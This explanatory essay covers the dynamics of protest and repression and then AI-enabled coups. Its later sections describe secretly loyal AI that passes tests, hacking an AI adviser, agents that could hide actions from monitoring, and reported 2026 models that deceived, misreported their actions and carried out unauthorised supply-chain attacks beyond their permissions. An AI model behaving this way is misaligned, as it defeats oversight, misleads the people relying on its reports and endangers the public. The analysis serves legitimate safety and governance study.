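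This makes the theory hard to test. A quiet country may be full of hidden opponents, or its people may be fairly content, and the theory allows for both. Researchers can partly tell these cases apart with list experiments. They ask half of a sample how many of three politicians they support, and ask the other half the same question with the ruler added to the list. Respondents don't have to say which politicians they support, but the difference between the two averages shows how many support the ruler. Frye, Gehlbach and two co-authors did this in Russia in early 2015 and put Vladimir Putin's support at about 80 per cent, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly. So an autocrat's apparent popularity is not always a product of fear, though very frightened people may distrust even an indirect question.

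### Seventy thousand people in Leipzig

East Germany in 1989 is the best-known case of a protest that grew in this way. People gathered on Mondays around prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig and then marched through the city. The figure below for 4 September comes from Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays! Badge* (the SED was the ruling communist party), and the one for 23 October from German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*. The others come from *October 2, 1989*, *October 9, 1989* and *November 6, 1989*, all by the Museum in der Runden Ecke in Leipzig.

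| Monday in 1989 | Estimated number of demonstrators |
|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 |
| 2 October | up to 20,000 |
| 9 October | at least 70,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 23 October | 250,000 |
| 6 November | up to 500,000 |

These counts are rough. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported only 50,000 marchers for 9 October. The figure of 500,000 is close to the whole population of Leipzig at the time, though many marchers came from elsewhere.

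The turning point was 9 October. In *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*, a witness's account, Schneider (1990) recalls that the local party and police had prepared for violence, but local leaders chose restraint. About 8,000 members of the security forces withdrew. Anyone thinking of marching the next Monday knew that 70,000 people had just marched unharmed. The state news agency and the main television news reported the march of 16 October, so people across the country learned of it and knew that others had too.

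Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) studied 42 of these Monday demonstrations, held between 1989 and 1991. She interpreted them as an informational cascade, in which people learn from others' actions what nobody would tell them openly. On her account, a march has most effect when it is larger than people expected and when moderates take part. People who see a thousand nurses and bus drivers march learn that discontent has spread to neighbours like themselves, which they would not learn from a march of a thousand known dissidents.

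In Granovetter's model, rioters learn nothing about one another's opinions and only want safety in numbers. The attendance figures fit both accounts, because each larger march made the next one safer and also revealed more discontent. Events outside Leipzig also mattered. Tens of thousands of East Germans had left through neighbouring countries that summer, and the Soviet Union, which had used tanks to put down a workers' revolt in 1953, showed no sign of doing so again. Some people may have marched because they expected a lighter penalty than before, regardless of how many others they thought would join them.

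### How private doubts settle the outcome

If people would join a revolt only when it had an 80 per cent chance of success, either everybody or nobody might revolt, and the theory could not predict which. Economists often analyse such cases with global games, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993. In a global game, each person is slightly unsure of the facts and has a slightly different private impression of them.

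Suppose nobody knows exactly what share of the population a revolt needs, and each person judges from different evidence. One has a cousin in the army, and another has noticed that the police look nervous. Someone who thinks the regime will fall whatever people do will join the revolt. Someone slightly less hopeful realises that many others are probably more hopeful and will join, so he joins too. The same reasoning then applies to the next person, who is a little less hopeful still. At the other end, someone who thinks the regime could survive even a general revolt stays at home. So does someone who thinks it is only a little weaker, because he expects many others to stay at home. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single level of perceived strength, where people switch from joining to staying at home.

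That level follows from the beliefs of someone exactly at the switching point. He can't tell whether other people's impressions are more or less hopeful than his, so he considers every turnout from nobody to everybody equally likely. If the revolt needs 20 per cent of the population, he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that enough people will join, which is exactly the chance he requires before joining himself. The revolt therefore succeeds if it needs less than 20 per cent and fails if it needs more, even though most of the failed revolts would have succeeded if everyone had joined.

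The penalty now has a definite effect. The gain from joining a successful revolt is still 2:

| Loss from joining a failed revolt | Chance of success he requires | Regime falls if a revolt needs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% of the population |
| 8 | 80% | 20% |
| 18 | 90% | 10% |
| 38 | 95% | 5% |

The argument fails if public information is too precise compared with private information, because people can then predict one another well enough that both outcomes become possible again. Suppose a published report lets everyone estimate the share a revolt needs, with a typical error of 10 percentage points. In the standard model with bell-shaped errors, private estimates must then have a typical error of no more than about 2.5 points for the model to predict a single outcome.

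It also needs some situation, however unlikely, in which a person would join alone. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita 2010) models a revolt with no such situation, and two equilibria remain. In one, a revolution never happens. In the other, a revolution is possible, and a violent vanguard can make it more likely by persuading people that hatred of the government is more widespread than they thought.

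In a laboratory test by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), players with private information came closer to the predicted switching point than players who all knew the same facts. But outcomes were about equally predictable in both groups, so uncertainty may matter less in practice than in the theory.

These models suggest that a ruler should care more about what people see together than about their private opinions. A subject who reads in the official newspaper that the army is loyal can doubt it and still worry that his neighbours will believe it. But propaganda must contain enough fact to be believable, as Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* If the newspaper would call the army loyal whatever happened, a rational reader has no reason to change his mind about the army or his neighbours.

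By the same logic, a censor can tolerate a lot of complaints if he stops the events that show people how many others share them. In a 2013 study of Chinese social media, King, Pan and Roberts found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government alone but removed posts that might bring people together in the street, including posts that supported the government.

If private doubts already protect a regime, it should also avoid dramatic public tests of its support, such as the televised rally where the crowd jeered Ceaușescu. It has less to lose from such a test if private doubts would bring it down.

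### A government that can strike only once

In most global games, people decide at the same time. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) studies a protest that people join one at a time while the government watches. The government can repress the protest only once, perhaps because repressing it twice would be politically ruinous, and it can punish only a limited number of protesters, chosen at random.

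Suppose the ruling group can make 10 arrests, each arrest harms the person arrested by 100 units, and joining a protest that everyone else will eventually join benefits a protester by 5 units. In a crowd of 100, each protester has a 10 per cent chance of arrest and an average loss of 10 units, so the threat deters him. In a crowd of 200, his average loss is 5 units, which equals his gain. Above 200, the threat deters no one, so Jehiel and Leduc call that size the dissuasion threshold.

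A government that cares about the future won't use its one chance to make arrests while the crowd is small. If it arrested people when the crowd reached 50, everybody else could join safely, whereas an unused threat would keep most of them at home. People know this, so the threat doesn't frighten the first 50. But when the crowd is about to pass 200, the government has to act or lose its deterrent without having arrested anyone. The threat is now believable, so the next person stays out. The crowd stops just short of 200, and the government arrests nobody. This is one answer to the problem of the dictator with one bullet, who had trouble convincing people that he would use it.

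Now suppose that people who join benefit only after 300 have joined. Everyone can work out that the crowd can't get past 200, so nobody joins. Without the government, patient people would all have joined, because the early ones would have known that the rest would follow.

Having more police can make this government worse off. If it could arrest 20 people, its threat would work against a crowd of up to 400, and the government would be tempted to wait longer, making a crowd of more than 300 possible. This changes if repression is likely to break up the movement, for example by removing its leaders. A government confident of doing that acts as soon as the first person joins, so nobody joins.

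The results depend on people joining one after another. If 1,000 people decide at the same moment and all come, each faces only a 1 per cent chance of arrest, so universal protest is an equilibrium even if joining is worthwhile only when at least 300 take part. The government would need more than 50 arrests to rule it out. This may be one reason church services were so useful in Leipzig. When thousands of people leave four churches on the same evening, the march doesn't have to pass through a stage with only fifty people.

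How quickly the police respond to a protest can matter more than how many people they arrest. Suppose 20 people join a protest every hour and the police can arrest 10. If the police act within an hour, each of the first 20 protesters has a 50 per cent chance of arrest. If they take a day, 480 people have joined and each has about a 2 per cent chance. Even a large police force may fail to deter people if it arrives late.

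In the first version of *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions*, Jehiel and Leduc (2024) used a lobby threatening politicians as their main example and concluded that a fast enough punisher could deter everyone with a "single bullet". Jehiel and Leduc (2025) weakened this claim in a revised version under the same title. They recognised that such a punisher may prefer to let the first person who joins go unpunished, because saving the bullet leaves a second facing an even chance of punishment, which is enough to keep him at home if the penalty is severe. In the revised model, speed limits how many people join, and prevents a movement altogether only if the movement needs more people than that.

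Protesters often don't know how many others there are, which tempts the government to wait. If the crowd has passed 200 without anyone noticing, repression would reveal that the danger was over, so the government holds back and hopes that people remain afraid. But people begin to guess that the crowd has passed the limit, and they join. When the government finally uses its one chance, everyone else is free to join. Jehiel and Leduc show that almost everybody can end up protesting. A government facing a small crowd would gain by publishing the crowd's true size, but it needs an independent source because nobody would believe the police.

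This can be reconciled with Kuran's model, in which governments survive because people don't know how many others would like to protest. That ignorance helps a ruler, but it hurts him if people overestimate how many are already protesting.

A few fearless people can use up the government's punishments, as the stubborn tenth did in the tax example. If the police can't tell who is fearless, they have to punish every fearless person who protests, or ordinary people will pretend to be fearless. If the police can tell, they can let the fearless protest and keep one punishment in reserve for anyone else. Jehiel and Leduc conclude that such a government would gain more from better detection than from more arrests.

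They acknowledge that the assumption of a single crackdown suits a democracy better than rule by threat. Given ten separate chances to arrest one person, the government in the example could hold the crowd to about ten people instead of 200. They also assume that the police always carry out the arrests, but in Leipzig nobody could be sure of that.

### What frightened people don't tell their ruler

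Fear keeps people from telling one another, or the ruler, what they think. The Canadian economist Ronald Wintrobe named this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a dictator, the less he knows about what they really want, and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

Gehlbach and colleagues accept that repression hides discontent but doubt that it always makes a ruler less safe, because it also gives him police who can deal with trouble quickly. In their model, the ruler and an opposition see the same public signs of his popularity. People cheer a popular ruler, but they may also cheer an unpopular one, and the more repressive he is, the more likely they are to do so. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his forces, which is easier if he already has a large repressive apparatus. The opposition can remove him only if he is unpopular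 and has not mobilised.

Here is an invented example. The ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular, and the opposition challenges him unless it is at least 70 per cent sure that he is. Suppose the people cheer:

| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler gets cheers | Chance that a ruler who gets cheers is popular | Cost of mobilising, as a share of the value of power | What happens after the cheers |
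|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 77% | 90% | He doesn't mobilise, and nobody challenges him |
| Moderate | 60% | 53% | 60% | He doesn't mobilise, the opposition challenges him, and he survives only if he is popular |
| Severe | 95% | 41% | 10% | He mobilises, perhaps for nothing, and nobody challenges him |

The mildly repressive ruler has no dilemma because everyone can believe the cheers. The moderate and severe rulers must either mobilise, perhaps needlessly, or stand down, perhaps in danger. If the people jeer, all three mobilise and survive, though the mild ruler loses a lot by doing so. On average, holding power is worth about 57 per cent of its full value to the mild ruler, 50 per cent to the moderate and 90 per cent to the severe, before subtracting the cost of building the apparatus. Wintrobe's warning therefore holds when a ruler moves from mild to moderate repression, but not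 from moderate to severe.

The opposition also doubts the cheers. If it believed them, it would leave the ruler alone, and his ignorance of his own popularity wouldn't matter. Gehlbach and colleagues argue that he can therefore help himself by holding elections that he might lose, since a victory would be no evidence of popularity if he always won. In the moderate case, the opposition would still believe a victory if an unpopular ruler could steal one slightly less than half the time. Such elections would raise the ruler's chance of surviving without mobilising from 53 to 75 per cent.

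The model has not been tested against the record of actual dictators, and it assumes the ruler and the opposition have the same information. A ruler with informers in every factory may know more than his opponents. But his informers may also tell him what he wants to hear, out of the same fear that makes crowds cheer him.

### Whether 3.5 per cent is enough

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each involved at least 1,000 people and tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

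They attributed the difference mainly to size. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants and the average violent one about 50,000, because old people, parents and cautious people can join a march or a strike more easily than a guerrilla band. Soldiers may also be more willing to change sides when the crowd includes their neighbours and nobody is shooting at them.

However, people may choose nonviolence where they already have a good chance of winning. Suppose any campaign succeeds 60 per cent of the time against a weak regime and 10 per cent of the time against a strong one, whatever its methods. If four-fifths of nonviolent campaigns face weak regimes and four-fifths of violent ones face strong regimes, half of the nonviolent campaigns will succeed and only a fifth of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan accounted for the differences between regimes that they could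 measure, and nonviolent campaigns still did better, but they could not measure everything rebels knew about their rulers when choosing their methods.

The data also omit some failures. A movement that police break up at 200 members never reaches the 1,000 needed to be included, and this is the kind of failure one would expect most often under rule by threat. The label "nonviolent" is also loose. Kadivar and Ketchley (2018) found that crowds had thrown stones or set fires in most of the democratic transitions that researchers had credited to nonviolent movements.

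Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign in the data that involved at least 3.5 per cent of the population at its peak had succeeded. A talk in 2013 made this famous as the "3.5% rule". In East Germany, 3.5 per cent of the population was about 575,000 people, but the authorities in Leipzig backed down when faced with a crowd equal to about 0.4 per cent.

In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth named two exceptions to the 3.5 per cent rule. A revolt in Brunei in 1962 and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011 both passed 3.5 per cent of the population and failed. Fewer than twenty campaigns had reached that level, so two failures noticeably lower the success rate. Chenoweth described the figure as a rule of thumb and warned that it came from movements that were not trying to reach it. Organisers who get 3.5 per cent of the population to one march may have less support than such a turnout used to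 indicate.

Large crowds can also result from success. The biggest march in Leipzig took place almost three weeks after Erich Honecker, the East German leader, had resigned. By then marching was much safer than in September, and many people who came had waited until the regime was giving way. Smaller crowds had already largely won, so judging by peak turnout alone would give these late marchers too much credit.

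Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that about 65 per cent of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent after 2010. Their average peak size fell from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent of the population over the same period. Chenoweth suggested that movements had come to rely too much on marches and too little on strikes and patient organising, and that governments had become better at dividing and monitoring them. Violent campaigns did even worse, with only about 8 per cent succeeding after 2010.

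## AI in place of soldiers and officials

The security forces in Leipzig withdrew instead of firing, and Ceaușescu fell once his army deserted him. Every ruler has depended on people who might do the same. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that artificial intelligence could end this dependence. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

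1. Anyone who wants to seize or hold power today needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of these soldiers, officials and workers.
3. Armies and governments will have strong reasons to use it.
4. Such AI could obey one person or a small group.
5. One person or a small group could therefore take power, and keep it, without wide cooperation.

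The AI in step 2 is far more capable than any that existed when the scenario was written. It outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers, and it can control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. At the time, experts disagreed about when or whether such AI would arrive, but many thought it plausible within five or ten years.

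Machines don't have to replace everyone for the argument to work. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 guards and needs 600 of them on duty to hold the capital. If 401 refuse, he falls. Now he replaces some of the guards with machines that always obey:

| Machines | Human guards left | Refusals needed to stop him | Share of human guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 401 | 40% |
| 300 | 700 | 401 | 57% |
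| 500 | 500 | 401 | 80% |
| 600 | 400 | No number is enough | – |

Replacing half the guards with AI doesn't change how many refusals it takes to stop the ruler. But a guard who is thinking of refusing must now expect four-fifths of his human colleagues to join him, instead of two-fifths. The example assumes that guards who refuse go home. If they fight, fewer may be enough.

The power to refuse orders has always been an unreliable protection. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, which human soldiers or police made possible. It argues that established democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. Refusal therefore protects people best in those democracies, and they would lose the most if machines replaced their soldiers. About two-thirds of the authoritarian rulers in Svolik's count fell to coups,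 so a dictator would be safer with obedient machines than with soldiers who could plot against him.

### Three ways AI could come to serve a few people

An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or a small group above law and institutions. This could happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. The training doesn't make clear which takes priority, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. In another, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers, and managers reject ethical limits beyond the law because such limits would slow the work. Heads of state and company executives have real authority, so a demand that machines obey them can look reasonable, especially in a crisis.

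A secret loyalty is a loyalty that someone deliberately builds into an AI system and hides from those who test or use it. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are best placed to do this. Once AI does most of the work of developing AI, an executive could order his company's systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. An army might eventually buy weapons these systems had designed. The army's tests would come very late, when the systems would already be working hard to pass them.

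Forethought conceded that secretly training a model to deceive its users was not yet practical in 2025. Developers could train a model to do this, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The training also took so much technical work that somebody would probably notice.

Exclusive access means that a few people can use much more powerful AI than everyone else. This would be dangerous even if no army had automated anything. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. A person with sole control of those copies could have them design weapons and build them secretly in automated factories. If the army did have autonomous weapons, that person could try to hack them instead. If one developer's AI had designed all of those weapons, exploiting a few shared flaws might be enough to disable or capture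 most of them.

Each of these dangers makes the others worse. An executive whose engineers are all obedient AI systems can build a secret loyalty to himself into other systems without any human seeing it. Those systems can then perform badly for everyone else, so that only he can use their full abilities.

AI could also help plotters who still rely on human soldiers. The plotters Singh studied went to the radio station to convince officers that the coup had already succeeded. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers consult the same AI adviser. Plotters hack the adviser so that it tells all of them that the army broadly supports the coup. Loyal officers can answer a broadcast with one of their own, as they did in Ghana, but they may not know what an adviser is telling their colleagues in private.

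### Taking power and keeping it

A group can seize power if it has enough force at one moment, while everybody else hesitates, but it needs people to work every day to keep that power. A usurper with a few thousand machine soldiers would still depend on people to run the power stations and grow the food, so a general strike might defeat him. Forethought argues that strikes would no longer be effective once AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could then replace even the people who had helped him, and might stay in power indefinitely.

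Allies who foresee that machines will replace them have a reason not to help a would-be ruler seize power. Suppose a coup has an 80 per cent chance of success. A general who joins it will gain 10 a year for as long as the new ruler needs him if it succeeds, and will lose 200 if it fails. If he thinks he will be needed for 20 years, his expected gain is 160 and his expected loss is 40, so he joins. If he thinks a machine will replace him after three years, his expected gain is only 24, so he stays out.

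Myerson's captains solved this problem by keeping the ability to depose their leader, but a leader with machine soldiers could take that ability away. AI may therefore help a leader keep power but make it harder to recruit human accomplices. That difficulty protects people only while a coup still needs accomplices, and if the accomplices foresee that they could lose the ability to depose the leader.

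*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a group that already governs, and so doesn't need a coup, could slowly stop needing its people. The paper argues that the police, the intelligence services and the army tie a government to its population in two ways. If the government does too much harm to the people it recruits from, its own forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. Automation would weaken both ties, and AI surveillance could help the government stop unrest before it grew.

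In this account, nobody has to intend the result. States automate to keep up with foreign rivals, to save money, and to get officials who don't take bribes or build up power of their own. Taxes on AI companies could also replace taxes on workers, so the government would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their people. The comparison supports the point about taxes better than the point about soldiers, because oil states still rely on human police.

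Forethought worries mainly about a few people taking control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect that even the people at the top could lose control, even if each AI system does what its designers intended. A ruling group's subjects could be in danger long before the rulers lose control. After twenty years of ordinary automation, a group too weak to stage a coup might hardly need anyone's cooperation.

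### What AI could do by late 2026

Forethought's assumptions about hacking looked much less speculative by the autumn of 2026. The American company OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level of computer-attack ability it calls "Critical". By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can, given suitable tools and access, discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing every stage. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, took part in an incident targeting Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

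Clearing a square or searching a farmhouse for hidden grain takes physical abilities that breaking into a server does not. According to Forethought, military AI in 2025 only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping its use legal. Forethought also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But cheap robots can't replace an army until they can do what soldiers do, and Forethought says matching people at every task would take significant technical progress.

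In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that the break-ins of 2026 point towards a military overthrow of governments. He argues that seizing armed power is much harder than many people in AI safety suppose. He is writing about AI that acts on its own, but his doubt also applies to a company executive, who would have to defeat an army from outside. It applies less well to a head of state, who already commands the army.

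*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent. That figure is lower mainly because his government could see him becoming too powerful and stop him. These estimates are one person's guesses, partly combined in a simple model, so the ranking deserves more weight than the percentages.

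Some governments already say they want to replace officials with AI. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky gives examples in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are ambitions, and ministers have reasons to exaggerate them.

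Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could free dictators from having to choose between loyal subordinates and able ones, either by monitoring officials more closely or by replacing them. Officials may resist, as they did with a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. A ruler who wants to replace his officials with machines needs those same officials to install the machines, which gives them a chance to resist.

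### The people who keep the machines running

Gunitsky's main objection to the project is that AI systems need a small staff of engineers and data scientists, so a dictator who automates his police still depends on people. Suppose 200 engineers and a fleet of machines replace 100,000 policemen. Each engineer is harder to replace than a policeman was, and 200 people can agree on a plan far more easily than 100,000 can. In that respect the ruler is in more danger than before.

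But 200 people are also few enough to pay lavishly and watch closely. The ruler could have the machines guard the engineers. The machines would then do the job of the ten committed enforcers who kept 90 colleagues in line, and nobody would have to guard the machines. This works only if the engineers can't reprogram them, but somebody has to be able to reprogram them when they break.

Engineers and chip makers who refuse to maintain or supply a ruler's machines might weaken his regime over months or years, but they could do little to stop a coup that took one night. If the engineers walk out, the machines on the street keep working until they fail or run out of power, which may give the ruler enough time to arrest the engineers. If a foreign chip maker stopped deliveries, the ruler would be limited in how many new machines he could run, but he could still use the ones he had.

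Rival AI developers might act faster. If several companies have systems of similar ability, each can use its own to check the others' for secret loyalties. In November 2026 no company was far ahead of every other in public products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely, with OpenAI claiming a lead over Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. Public products are only a rough guide to what companies have, since they use new models internally for months before release.

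Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall, either because costs rise or because a government merges them into one national project. The first company whose AI can speed up its own development might also pull far ahead of the others. Relying on competition as a safeguard has another drawback, because fear of falling behind is one of the main reasons an army might deploy machines it hasn't tested properly.

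All these vetoes last only as long as machines need people. Robots that could run factories and repair one another would end these vetoes, and Forethought's argument allows for such robots. Gunitsky doesn't expect AI to run itself in the foreseeable future, though he spoke to a prominent AI researcher who was convinced it soon would.

### Machines that exceed their orders

Step 4 of the argument requires machines that obey, and in 2026 OpenAI had trouble making them. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, misreported what it had done in some tests, and tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds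 that the model had become better at finishing difficult jobs. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles while staying within its limits.

The UK's AI Security Institute had found similar behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye reports that it completed these attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older model. Sometimes the model reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway because it thought it harmless. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

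A machine that exceeds its orders is disobedient, but this would not protect subjects as a soldier's refusal to fire does, because the machine may arrest people the ruler meant to leave alone. Such arrests would also weaken the ruler's threats, since obeying would no longer keep people safe. If the machine also misreported what it had done, the ruler would be as badly informed as a dictator surrounded by flatterers. These faults might persuade a cautious ruler to wait, as they persuaded OpenAI, but they don't give anyone the power to stop him.

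Developers are also trying to remove these faults. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The next day, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it could not yet fully rely on alignment (getting AI to behave as people intend) to prevent harm during research. It therefore trained its most advanced models without live internet access. If developers can make AI follow its instructions strictly, it will be safer for ordinary customers but also more useful to a tyrant. It would protect his subjects only if it also refused some instructions.

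Forethought says its argument holds whether or not developers solve alignment. If they do, they can align AI to a few people or to society. If they fail without noticing, someone may stage a coup with AI that only appears loyal, and may hold power for a while before the AI takes it. Only an obvious failure is likely to deter anyone, and GPT-6.1 Astra was such a case.

This answer is convincing about seizing power, which requires machines to obey for a few days, but weaker about holding it, because a ruler loses power if his machines eventually turn on him. His subjects would gain nothing from his fall if the machines went on ruling them. For Step 5, therefore, a small human group needs machines that really obey if it is to rule for long, but machines that only appear to obey are enough for it to destroy the existing government.

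### Who may use the strongest hacking tools

AI companies already withhold some of their models' abilities from the public. In September 2026 Axios reported, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's full hacking abilities. Earlier that year Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release and offered it to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

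The security reasons for this are strong. Attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders can repair, so whoever finds a flaw first has an advantage. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI discovered in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, while its AI agents were testing the company's defences. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI reported it, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions. If everyone had received the same tools on the same day, criminals might have found the flaw first.

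Forethought recommends much the same order of release, in which the people who secure critical systems get strong hacking abilities first, overseen by several independent parties, and others get them later. It warns most strongly against giving such abilities to only one actor. The arrangements of 2026 did not give any one actor exclusive access in this sense, because several companies had strong models and outside partners could use some of them.

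Decisions were concentrated in a private company, which chose which banks and software firms could prepare for attacks that its own model made possible, and which had to wait. A company could give the same explanation for restricting access whether it meant well or wanted to keep a secret advantage, so outsiders need some way to see how insiders use the model. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, tested part of this kind of oversight in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

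### Models that refuse

The most direct safeguard is an AI that won't help anyone seize power. Forethought recommends that developers write this into the published rules on which they train their models, along with duties to follow the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power. According to the constitution, such attempts have always needed the cooperation of many people, so Claude should refuse as a soldier or an official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

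Such a model could be a better check on a ruler than an army in one way. Ceaușescu's soldiers each had to guess what the others would do, but a thousand copies of one model will make much the same decision, so none has to wait for the rest. However, the copies will also make the same mistakes, so a legal argument that persuades one to obey will probably persuade them all, and the ruler can have another AI search for that argument.

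Rules of this kind are hardest to apply in the cases that matter most. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each call the other's orders illegal. Forethought considers three ways to settle what a model should do:

- The model could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but this would give the writers enormous power, including the power to have intentions that nobody else could see.
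- It could follow a committee or a court, which might then stage a coup of its own.
- It could judge for itself what the text reasonably means, but it might accept a loophole that no one had foreseen.

Forethought does not settle on any of them. It recommends testing models on a very large number of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on the models.

A plotter can also divide his plan into requests that each look innocent. Lobbying is legal, and people look for flaws in an army's network in order to repair them. A model may not detect the plan from a single conversation, so Forethought wants companies to keep records and review them for patterns across many sessions. Companies also make versions of their models with few restrictions, which some employees use for research. An executive with access to one of these wouldn't have to get around the safeguards on a restricted model.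 Anthropic's constitution covers its general models but doesn't fully apply to some specialised ones.

### Audits, suppliers and shared command

To check for secret loyalties, auditors examine a model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code that trained it. They can't rely on behaviour alone, because a secretly loyal system would behave well during a test. Companies can also record a digital fingerprint of a finished model and use it later to check that nobody has altered the model. This would reveal tampering after training, but not a loyalty inserted during training, because the model would already have that loyalty when the fingerprint was recorded.

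The worst case for auditors is a developer far ahead of everyone else, because it may be better at hiding a loyalty in its AI than any outsider is at finding it. If the auditors use that developer's AI, it may be loyal to the person they are investigating. Forethought therefore wants auditors to have the same AI research tools as the company, and different human teams to control different stages of development even after AI could do all the work.

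Buying from several suppliers limits the damage if an audit fails. Suppose a plotter needs 60 per cent of an army's machines, and there is a 10 per cent chance that each supplier has made its machines secretly loyal to him. If one supplier provides them all, his chance is 10 per cent. If five suppliers provide a fifth each, he needs at least three of them, and his chance falls to about 0.9 per cent if the five risks are independent. But if all five used the same developer's AI to design their machines, one secret loyalty could spread to all of them, and his chance could be 10 per cent again. Forethought therefore says that the AI behind the machines must come from several developers too.

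None of this helps if every machine, whoever made it, openly obeys one commander. Forethought suggests putting small groups of machines under separate human officers, or requiring several people to approve an order to a large group and perhaps letting a court veto the order. Officers with that power could restrain their leader as Myerson's captains do. An off-switch that didn't depend on the AI's judgement could stop machines that had already joined a coup.

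More tentatively, Forethought proposes that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that only human soldiers should deal with a domestic uprising. This would keep people who can refuse orders in the role where subjects most need them. The proposal's weakness is that the government decides who counts as a foreign invader.

Shared command is also slow, and armies buy autonomous weapons partly for their speed. A head of state could suspend the extra approvals during a war, or by claiming that one was about to start. Forethought accepts that a determined leader might remove many of its safeguards, but thinks they would still help. Removing some would require other people's consent, and many leaders might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

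### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, such as those related to hacking and biological weapons, to stop the models from gaining unintended access to other systems, and to accept independent checks on how well these measures work.

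Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. Each company was to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls were to follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

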